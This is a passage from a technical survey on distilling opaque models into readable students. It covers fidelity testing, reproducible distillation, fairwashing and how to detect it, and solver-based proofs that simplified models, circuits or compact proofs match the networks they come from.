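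Fidelity can also differ between groups that an analyst might not think to compare. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) used LIME to explain how a language model answered school exam questions. LIME fits a simple linear model to an opaque model's outputs around one input. Fidelity was above 90% in microeconomics, psychology and world history but lower in computer science, chemistry and physics. An analyst who checks 20 groups will probably find one where fidelity looks low by chance, so she should confirm that result on new queries.

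Random queries rarely find rare disagreements. If the models disagree about one applicant in 10,000, 1,000 queries have less than a 10% chance of including such a person. The analyst can look in more promising places:

- She can test applicants whose probability of repaying, according to the teacher, is close to the cut-off for approval.
- She can take real applicants and move one feature just across each of the tree's thresholds, to see whether the teacher's answer changes when the tree's does.
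- She can pick applicants who reach the same leaf but differ in features that the tree doesn't test there, such as a recent house move.

She can't count the disagreements she finds this way towards the fidelity figure, because they don't come from a random sample. But each one shows a kind of applicant for whom the tree doesn't match the teacher, and she can then estimate how common such applicants are. For some pairs of models, a solver can search every possible input for disagreements.

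### When a new query set gives a different tree

A student can do well on all these tests even if its structure depends on chance. If two features carry nearly the same information, like salary and monthly pay, which one the tree tests first may depend on the queries the algorithm happens to receive.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that this matters less when the tree replaces the teacher, because the tree then accurately describes how the bank decides, even if its structure is partly accidental. But if people read the tree to learn about the teacher, a second run should give them the same tree.

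Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, propose a test that works for any type of student. The teacher stays fixed throughout:

1. Build many candidate students, for example 100 trees, each fitted to its own synthetic query set.
2. Group the candidates by structure. Two trees belong together if they test the same features in the same places, even with different cut-offs.
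3. Run the teacher on another synthetic query set, starting with 1,000 queries, and keep the student in each group that matches it best.
4. Take the best student overall. For each rival, estimate the probability that a new query set of the same size would rank the rival higher.
5. Stop if these probabilities add up to less than 5%. Otherwise, calculate how many queries would be enough and start again with that number, up to a limit of 100,000.

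The fourth step compares average losses, where a student's loss on a query measures how badly it matches the teacher. Let $d$ be the gap between the rival's average loss and the best student's, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the difference between their losses on a single query. With $n$ queries, the measured gap has variance $\sigma^2/n$. A gap measured on a second query set would have the same variance, so the change from one set to the other has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. To keep the chance of a reversal below $\alpha$, the observed gap must be larger than $Z_\alpha\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$, which means that

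$$n>\frac{2Z_\alpha^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

At the 5% level, $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645. Suppose two trees give different answers on 9% of inputs, and the loss is 1 for a mismatch with the teacher and 0 for a match. With two possible outputs, exactly one of the trees matches the teacher on each of those inputs. If the first tree is the one that matches on 5% of all inputs and the second on 4%, their fidelities differ by one point. The variance is $0.09-0.01^2=0.0899$, so

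$$n>\frac{2\times1.645^2\times0.0899}{0.01^2}\approx4{,}900.$$

If the gap were half a point, the analyst would need about 19,500 queries, four times as many. If the best tree had 20 rivals, each one point behind, the analyst could allow each only a 0.25% chance of overtaking it, and the number of queries needed would rise from 4,900 to about 14,200. A thousand queries can be enough to estimate a tree's fidelity to within 1.4 points but far too few to identify the best tree.

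### How stable the students became

Zhou, Xu and Hooker tried this on two medical datasets, one of 961 mammogram records and one of 569 breast tissue samples, with a random forest as the teacher. They limited trees to a depth of three, rule lists to three rules, and formulas to a similar size. The table shows how many of 100 runs produced the most common structure:

| Student | Mammograms, 1,000 queries | Mammograms, with the test | Tissue samples, 1,000 queries | Tissue samples, with the test |
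|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 44 | 100 | 11 | 94 |
| Rule list | 21 | 94 | 33 | 100 |
| Formula | 66 | 83 | 48 | 95 |

Some of the differences between runs would matter to a doctor. With 1,000 mammogram queries, the first test in the most common trees was whether the tumour's shape was irregular, but in at least 27 runs it was whether the tumour had a well-defined margin. The two most common trees differed from each other only in the age range used in one of their last tests.

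Repeating a small experiment and taking the most common answer is unreliable. The mammogram rule list that appeared most often with 1,000 queries appeared in 21 runs, but in only one run with the test. Another list appeared in 19 runs with 1,000 queries and in 94 with the test.

The method works only for small students. With trees of depth seven on the tissue samples, the test seemed to add no stability. So many different trees matched the forest almost equally well that the rule required more queries than the researchers could run. A stable structure may also be unfaithful, because the test only compares candidates with each other, and the best of them may still match the teacher poorly.

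The older method in *Approximation Trees* checks one split at a time. At each node, the algorithm keeps querying the teacher until one split is reliably better than the alternatives or the number of queries reaches 500,000. On eight datasets, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker compared this with growing the whole tree from one fixed set of queries, nine times as large as the training data. In 100 runs, the fixed query sets produced between 70 and 100 different trees, and the adaptive method produced between 4 and 41, counting trees with different cut-offs as different. Both kinds of tree agreed with the teacher forest about equally often, roughly 80% of the time on several datasets, so measuring fidelity did not reveal the instability.

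In one of these experiments, the teacher was a forest that diagnosed severe depression from the answers to 88 questions. The same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. It needs at most five answers from each patient and agrees with the forest 90% of the time.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker also ran the older method on their two datasets. Its most common tree appeared in 80 of 100 runs for the mammograms and 14 of 100 for the tissue samples, compared with 100 and 94 for the new method. They suspect that testing splits one after another makes the overall risk harder to control. A simple calculation supports this. If each of a tree's 31 splits has a 95% chance of coming out the same, the whole tree has only about a 20% chance.

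However, the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The 2018 experiments found the same tree in 69 of 100 runs on what appears to be the same tissue data, even though those trees were deeper. Those experiments allowed up to 500,000 queries per split, five times the limit in the later comparison.

Neither method accounts for changes in the teacher. If the bank retrains its network on next year's loans, the best tree may change no matter how many queries the analyst used. She could retrain the teacher on several resampled versions of the data and distil each resulting network, but Zhou, Xu and Hooker warn that this may take too much computation and give a poor estimate of how much the teacher varies.

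### Unlikely inputs

Stability tests need far more queries than most datasets have records, so the analyst has to generate more. Zhou, Xu and Hooker start from real records, add random noise to each continuous feature, and flip each yes/no feature with a probability of 0.1. If the bank did this with ten yes/no features, about 65% of its synthetic applicants would differ from the original person in at least one of them. Some would have combinations of features that no real person could have, and the teacher's predictions for them may be arbitrary.

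These inputs can determine which tree is chosen. Zhou, Xu and Hooker found that trees of depth three became more stable when they generated each feature independently, which produces more odd combinations. They note that wider sampling makes it easier to tell candidates apart, but perhaps only through combinations that people are unlikely to see in practice. For example, a bank could get the same tree every time because of how that tree treats applicants who could not exist.

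To check for this, the analyst can train a classifier to tell the synthetic applicants from real ones. If the classifier does this easily, the synthetic applicants are poor stand-ins for real ones, and she shouldn't use them to calculate the final fidelity figure.

A dishonest company can also exploit unrealistic queries. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a detector recognises an auditor's queries because they don't look like the training data. The system answers those queries with a harmless model and everyone else's with a discriminatory one. LIME and SHAP, which both rely on artificial variations of an input, then produce explanations that look fair. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated the attack and reports that a metric called AXE always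 scored the correct attributions above the manipulated ones. However, that test covered lists of important features, not student models such as trees.

### New populations

A fidelity figure can also become wrong when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a tree agrees with its teacher on 99% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones. If 3% of applicants are self-employed, overall fidelity is 98.1%. If the bank launches a product for small businesses and their share rises to half, fidelity falls to 84.5%, although neither model has changed. The analyst can predict this drop from the subgroup figures if agreement within each group stays the same.

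She can't make that calculation for kinds of input the test didn't include. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this with small transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening brackets. The original models were perfect on bracket patterns they had seen in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

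The researchers then simplified the part of each model that decides which earlier bracket to attend to. In one version, they reduced the vectors that the model compares to make this choice to four dimensions. The simplified model's predictions matched the original's almost exactly on familiar patterns but differed considerably on new ones. Someone who had tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that the simplified model described the original very well, and would then have wrongly predicted that the original fails on new patterns.

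These four dimensions came from a sample of training strings, which may explain why they left out what the model uses on other strings. But a simplification that used no data also failed. When Friedman and colleagues made the model put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The simplified model is therefore misleading about how the original handles deep nesting.

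Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The size of the gap varied with the kind of prediction. They suggest that the gaps are largest for tasks such as matching brackets because the model has to use one particular feature precisely, whereas other predictions draw on several local clues. An analyst who expects a model to be used on a new population should therefore test the most rule-like decisions first, such as refusing every applicant under 18.

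### Fairwashing

Because many students can agree with a teacher about equally well, a company with an unfair model can search among them for one that looks fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) call this *fairwashing*. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable answer.

Suppose women make up 10% of applicants, and a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women, an unfairness of 0.20. A student that copies every decision but approves another 20% of all women would have zero unfairness and 98% fidelity. If half of the applicants were women, the same change would reduce fidelity to 90%, so unfair treatment is easier to hide when the affected group is small.

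To find such students, Aïvodji and colleagues modified CORELS, the exact search for rule lists. Their version, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{mismatches}+\beta\times\text{unfairness}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules},$$

where mismatches are the share of people on whom the list and the teacher disagree. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to looking fair. For each setting, the program lists 50 candidates, from which the company can choose. The researchers took the candidate with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the teacher's unfairness:

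| Dataset | Groups | Teacher's unfairness | Student's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes over $50,000) | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica (reoffending) | By race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An audit tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the teacher model for predicting income and the least important in its student. The student model for predicting reoffending is less convincing, because its predictions differ from its teacher's for about one person in four.

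A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested four datasets, four types of teacher and four measures of unfairness. Logistic regression students with less than half the teacher's unfairness had fidelities above 92% for incomes, 96% for a bank's marketing calls, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card defaults. Students trained without a fairness requirement had only slightly higher fidelities.

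Some of these results are only weak evidence of the danger. The credit card teachers had an unfairness of at most 0.04, so there was little to hide. A student that gives everybody the same answer has an unfairness of zero, and if that answer is that the customer will decline a marketing offer, it will also agree with a teacher that predicts this for nearly every customer. Even a useless student can therefore look both fair and faithful. The income and reoffending results are stronger evidence, because the rates of favourable answers differed by 0.16 to 0.28 between the groups.

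### Detecting a fairwashed student

Testing a fairwashed student on people the company didn't use to build it would usually fail to expose it, because the follow-up found that most such students kept similar fidelity and unfairness on new people. The 2019 experiments had given the test some support, since fidelity tended to be slightly lower on new people.

The students also agreed with models other than their teachers. One student matched its teacher, a neural network, on 95% of people in the income data, and matched three other types of model on 93% to 95%. This is to be expected if the four models mostly agree with each other, but it means a company could update its model and keep using the old explanation.

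An auditor who can query the teacher and knows which group each person belongs to can measure this kind of unfairness without the student, by comparing the teacher's approval rates between groups. Fairwashing is mainly a risk for people who see only the student and its fidelity figure.

In *Washing the Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) propose comparing fidelity between groups. In the example with 10% women, fidelity is 100% for men but only 80% for women, even though it is 98% overall. Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, measures this kind of difference. They report that the difference was significantly larger for fairwashed students than for honest ones, even when the company knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

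But a student trained in good faith can also match its teacher better in one group than another. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some divergence is inevitable with an imperfect student, and that no method can rule out fairwashing completely. An auditor who uses Shamsabadi and colleagues' approach therefore has to decide how much divergence is suspicious.

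She should also look at the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the teacher approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the student refuses another 5% of the men and approves another 5% of the women. The unfairness falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Fidelity is 95% in both groups, so comparing fidelity alone would not reveal this change. She would find it by counting, in each group, how many decisions changed to refusals and how many to approvals.

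In a follow-up, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the risk of fairwashing before anyone presents a student. The auditor sets a minimum fidelity, such as 95%, and searches for the least and most unfair students that reach it. If the range is wide, a fair-looking student is poor evidence that the teacher is fair. For a neural network teacher, the range was wider on the income data than on the reoffending data, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on the income data. The range shows how much room a company has to mislead, but not whether it has done so.

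All these checks assume that the teacher's outputs are genuine, but a company could also change the answers it gives to an auditor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests for this by looking for inconsistencies between two sources of information about the model's decisions. On the income data, the method detected three kinds of manipulation with probabilities of 57%, 70% and 80%.

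## Proving agreement

However many applicants an analyst samples, a few disagreements may remain among those she didn't test. For some pairs of models, a program can rule this out by covering every input in a stated domain. Such proofs can support three different claims, which are easy to confuse:

1. The student gives the same answer as the teacher on every input in the domain.
2. The student has a desired property, for example that the bank's tree never approves anyone under 18.
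3. The teacher has that property, so the bank's network never approves anyone under 18 either.

Suppose the test at the top of the tree refuses everyone under 18. Anyone can see this by reading the tree, but the network may still approve a 17-year-old with a high income. If the models agree on 99.9% of a million applicants, they disagree on a thousand, and some of those could be minors whom the network approves. A proof that the models agree on all applicants under 18 would show that the network refuses them too. Without it, the bank has proved the property only for the tree, just as Bastani and colleagues proved properties only of the trees they extracted with VIPER.

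Claims about averages don't require the models to agree on every applicant. If the models disagree on at most 0.1% of applicants, their approval rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and so do their accuracies. For models that output probabilities, it is enough to limit the largest difference between their outputs. For example, if the tree never gives a minor a probability above 0.30, and the network's output for a minor is always within 0.05 of the tree's, then the network never gives a minor a probability above 0.35.

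### Comparing two trees

Each leaf of a tree covers a box, defined by lower and upper limits on the features. If one tree has 20 leaves and another has 30, their boxes overlap in at most 20 × 30 = 600 regions, and within each region both trees give a constant answer. To find an overlap, a program takes the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits for every feature.

For example, one tree might approve applicants with incomes between 20,000 and 40,000 and at most two missed payments, while the other refuses those with incomes above 35,000 and at least one missed payment. They disagree about everyone with an income between 35,000 and 40,000 and one or two missed payments. If the trees agree in every region, they match on every possible input. Otherwise, the analyst has a complete list of the disagreements and can count how many real applicants each one affects.

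The same method is impractical for ensembles. Ten trees with eight leaves each have $8^{10}$ (about a billion) combinations of leaves, although many are empty.

### Turning a forest into one tree

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to find the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as a forest on every possible input. The name comes from the older born-again trees, which don't guarantee this agreement.

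A forest's answer can change only at a threshold that one of its trees uses. Cutting every feature at all its thresholds therefore divides the inputs into small boxes, called cells, and the forest's answer is constant within each cell. A *region* is a larger box made up of neighbouring cells. For each region $R$, the algorithm calculates $\Phi(R)$, the smallest depth at which a tree can match the forest throughout the region:

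$$\Phi(R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the forest gives one answer throughout } R\\[4pt] \displaystyle\min_{\text{cuts}}\Big(1+\max\big\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\,\Phi(R_{\text{right}})\big\}\Big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm uses *dynamic programming*, which means it stores the result for each region and reuses it, because different sequences of cuts often lead to the same region. For example, cutting on income and then on missed payments produces the same region as cutting in the opposite order.

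The algorithm also uses binary search to avoid trying every cut. As a cut moves to the right, the left part grows and the right part shrinks, so the depth required on the left never falls and the depth required on the right never rises. The best cut is where the two depths meet. Even so, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with nine thresholds each give 10 billion cells and about $2.5\times10^{17}$ regions, though the algorithm usually visits only a small share of them.

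Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each, after grouping continuous features into ten ranges. These are the average results when the algorithm minimises the number of leaves, which takes longer than minimising depth because the binary search no longer works:

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the equivalent tree | Time in seconds | Leaves after pruning |
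|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 43 | 12 | 0.01 | 6 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 0.10 | 11 |
| FICO credit | 47 | 39 | 0.23 | 12 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 18 | 31 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 6 | 14 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 1,381 | 23 |

The HTRU2 and breast cancer trees both match their forests exactly. The HTRU2 tree is readable, but the breast cancer tree has 890 leaves, too many for anyone to follow, and no smaller tree matches the same forest everywhere.

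Many of these leaves cover combinations of values that never occur in the training data. Vidal and colleagues therefore also pruned each tree by removing every split that had training examples on only one side. In their main comparison, pruning changed accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. But a pruned tree is guaranteed to match the forest only on the training examples, so the bank couldn't use it to prove anything about how the forest treats new applicants. A safer approach would be to exclude impossible applicants from the domain first, then look for the smallest tree that matches the forest on everyone else.

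A faster version of the algorithm chooses its cuts from a random sample of cells and uses a solver to prove that the forest gives only one answer within each leaf. The trees still match the forest exactly. They have about 20% more leaves on average, but the average time falls from 234 seconds to 0.3. This version took less than a minute on a dataset with over 130,000 rows and 50 features.

### Why the problem is hard

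Finding the smallest equivalent tree is *NP-hard*, so probably no algorithm is fast for every forest. Vidal and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a forest. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies all $k$ conditions. Each condition involves three variables and fails for exactly one of their eight combinations of values.

For each of the puzzle's $k$ conditions, the proof uses a tree with eight leaves that votes "yes" unless the condition fails. It then adds $k-1$ trees that always vote "no". The forest has $2k-1$ votes, so it answers "yes" only if all $k$ conditions hold. If the puzzle has no solution, the forest always answers "no", and the smallest equivalent tree is a single "no" leaf. A fast method for finding the smallest equivalent tree would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. So would a fast method for checking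 whether a given tree matches a forest, since one could check the single "no" leaf.

These results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers often handle large NP-hard problems in practice, and that solvers for integer programming have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware.

### Checking a network against a student

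A solver can also compare a network with a tree or another readable student. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Write the domain as limits on the inputs.
2. Write the network as equations. Its units are often ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit has two linear cases.
3. Write the student in the same form. For a tree, each leaf becomes a set of inequalities.
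4. Have the solver look for an input in the domain on which the two answers differ.

If the solver finds an input on which the two models disagree, the analyst can confirm the disagreement by running both models on it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, this proves that the models agree on the whole domain. If the solver runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

Suppose a teacher outputs yes when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and a student outputs yes when $x_1$ exceeds 0.5. The point $x_1=0.4$, $x_2=0.9$ is a counterexample to their agreement, because the teacher outputs yes (the sum is 1.3) and the student outputs no. If the domain contains only points where $x_2$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_1$ is either at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, the models always agree, because the sum is at most 0.9 when $x_1$ is low and at least 1.1 when it is high.

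A network with 50 ReLUs has up to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations of cases. Solvers can skip most of these if the domain is small, because many units then stay in one case throughout. Many tools also replace the exact equations with upper and lower bounds on each unit's output. This is faster and still produces valid proofs, but it sometimes fails to prove that two models agree when they do.

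Counterexamples also help to repair the student, as they did with the tree for Pong. The analyst can run the solver again after each repair, whereas if she checked agreement by testing, she would need a fresh test sample each time.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

The same approach can show whether a circuit behaves like the whole network it came from. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) combines a network and a copy of it, in which the parts outside the circuit are fixed at zero, into one larger network. Both halves receive the same image. A verification tool then tries to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every image in a small continuous region around some chosen images.

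To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and tried removing one part at a time. A part is a neuron for the MNIST digits and a filter for the other datasets. They kept a removal only if the tool could still prove the match. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked each removal only on sampled images.

| Dataset | Parts, sampled search | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Parts, proved search | Time, proved search |
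|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every circuit from the proved search matches throughout its region, since the search never accepts one that doesn't. Surprisingly, these circuits needed only one to three more parts on average than those from the sampled search. The table shows that a circuit can match on sampled images and fail on images very close to them. The comparison somewhat favors the proved search, because the sampled search took less than a second. A search that spent ten minutes looking for images where a circuit fails would probably have rejected many of the failing circuits.

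Fixing the other parts at zero is arbitrary, so Hadad and colleagues also proved a different kind of match, which must hold for any values those parts could have on images in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by fixing the other parts at zero or average values passed this test, depending on the dataset.

Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose a circuit has three parts that compute $a$, $b$ and $b$ again, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of them equal 1. The two copies of $b$ cancel out, so removing both leaves $a$, which gives the same answers. But removing only one copy changes the output, so a search that tests single removals would keep all three parts. They prove that their search avoids this problem if adding parts to a matching circuit never breaks the match, and they identify combinations of guarantees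 for which this condition holds.

The networks come from standard benchmarks for verification tools, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that these tools can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Each proof also covers only the neighbourhood of a few images. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves narrower statements about attention in transformers, for example that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same throughout a bounded neighbourhood of an input.

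### A counterexample to a program

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses solvers to check explanations of transformer circuits. One experiment concerns a circuit that closes quotation marks, taken from Gao and colleagues' work on sparse transformers. Somani proposed a short program as a description of the circuit, and it agreed with the circuit on every example in a finite dataset. To check other inputs, Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit, because a solver can handle such a network more easily.

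The solver found that the circuit and the program disagree on a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The circuit closes the quotation with a single mark, while the program uses a double one. The program's answer looks correct, so the program would have scored higher on a test of accuracy, but it still describes the circuit wrongly. On a similar task with brackets, the solver proved that another program matched the imitation on every input in the chosen domain.

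### Networks that route around a program

Somani also replaced attention heads inside transformers with programs, starting with a network of about 8,000 weights. After retraining, the network could do its task again, but it had learned to do so without relying on the program. Somani then changed the training so that the network had to depend on each replaced head individually, but the work moved to a different head. The method that succeeded also tested the network during training with the programs removed, both separately and together, and replaced the head that had taken over the work with a program.

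This method failed on a model the size of GPT-2. The retrained model got every answer right, but removing all the programs together did not change its answers. Somani traced this to a route already in the original model, which still chose the right quotation mark for 1,256 of 1,280 prompts after the two relevant heads were deleted.

Somani therefore froze every weight outside the programs and trained only the weights that carry the programs' output to the rest of the network. Those weights have no effect once the programs are removed, so this training can't create a new route around the programs, though the old one remains.

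### The circuit verified on 1,280 prompts

The final circuit has three connections. They lead from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to a head controlled by a program, and from that head to the output. Somani proved four properties for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

- The circuit always chooses the right one of the two quotation marks.
- Its choice doesn't depend on irrelevant content in the prompt.
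- Deleting any one of the connections changes the answer for 640 prompts.
- Small changes to the model's final internal values never change the answer.

The last property follows from a short calculation. Let $m$ be the lead of the right mark's score over the other's, and let $u$ and $v$ be the output weights for the two marks. If every internal value moves by at most $\epsilon$, the lead can shrink by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|u_i-v_i|$. The answer is therefore safe as long as

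$$\epsilon<\frac{m}{\sum_i|u_i-v_i|}.$$

The smallest value of the right-hand side for any of the prompts was 0.015. All the proofs together took 67 seconds.

The proofs apply to a modified model. Somani had trained it with sparser attention and a different activation function from GPT-2's, removed its normalisation steps, installed the program and retrained the weights around it. The proofs therefore don't cover GPT-2, or how the model closed quotation marks before these changes. They also don't show that the modified model depends on the circuit, because it still has its old route for closing quotation marks. Tan, Maynard and colleagues note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

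Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to show that it answers them correctly. The proof about small changes goes further because it covers infinitely many cases, but these are changes to internal values, not new prompts. Somani also used the same prompts to choose the program, train the weights and select the circuit, and reports that the solver found a failure on a short input outside the list.

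Somani's earlier attempts show why a near-perfect score on a sample is poor evidence of exact agreement. Before installing any programs, Somani extracted circuits from the larger model and tested them on new prompts. Successive bracket circuits were right on 247 and then 255 of 256 prompts. In the last round, a bracket circuit was right on all 512 prompts, but only because it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. The quotation circuit in that round missed one prompt.

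### Compact proofs

The most direct way to prove a property of a teacher is to analyze the teacher itself and use an explanation only to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

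The small models have only $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This doesn't work for larger models with far more inputs, so Gross and colleagues worked out how the small models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one smaller, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

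They turned this understanding into 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy. One strategy considers only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because of how attention averages its inputs, a model that is right on the relevant simpler inputs must also be right on the more varied input they came from.

Shorter proofs also assume the worst about some parts of the model. For example, the last number in the list has a small direct effect on the output. A proof can assume that this effect is always as harmful as it could be for any last number, instead of calculating it for each pair of last and largest numbers.

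| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about some parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but combine the worst cases more crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The understanding behind the second strategy makes the proof about four million times shorter, with a loss of less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 loses 25 points.

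The methods in the last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two parts of a model contribute $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so a crude proof that adds them gives a lower bound of −10. The better method first moves the predictable part of one contribution into the other, so the two cancel before it takes the worst case.

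A wrong explanation can weaken the bound but can't make such a proof false, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the bound to judge the explanation. Among proofs that treated attention as a single simple pattern, the bound tended to be higher for models that fitted this pattern more closely.

The main obstacle is that small errors with no known pattern can add up, which Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". A hundred independent errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 10, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for 100. When they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. They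 suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. Their transformers also lacked the MLPs and normalisation that ordinary language models have.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks trained on a task from abstract algebra. Its new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, which is good evidence that it accounts for more of what the networks do.

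Until recently, researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to construct them from a *crosscoder*, a tool that describes the activity in all of a network's layers using one shared list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error in this description at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\text{new error at layer } l,$$

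where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers. Current crosscoders have errors too large to give a useful bound for a complete model, although the bounds within a single MLP layer can be informative.

Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In a small language model that writes stories, adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training made one feature dominate a neuron more often. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its performance with all features, compared with 10% for the standard one. Stronger penalties made the crosscoder's description of the model less accurate, so reducing one source of error eventually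 increases another.
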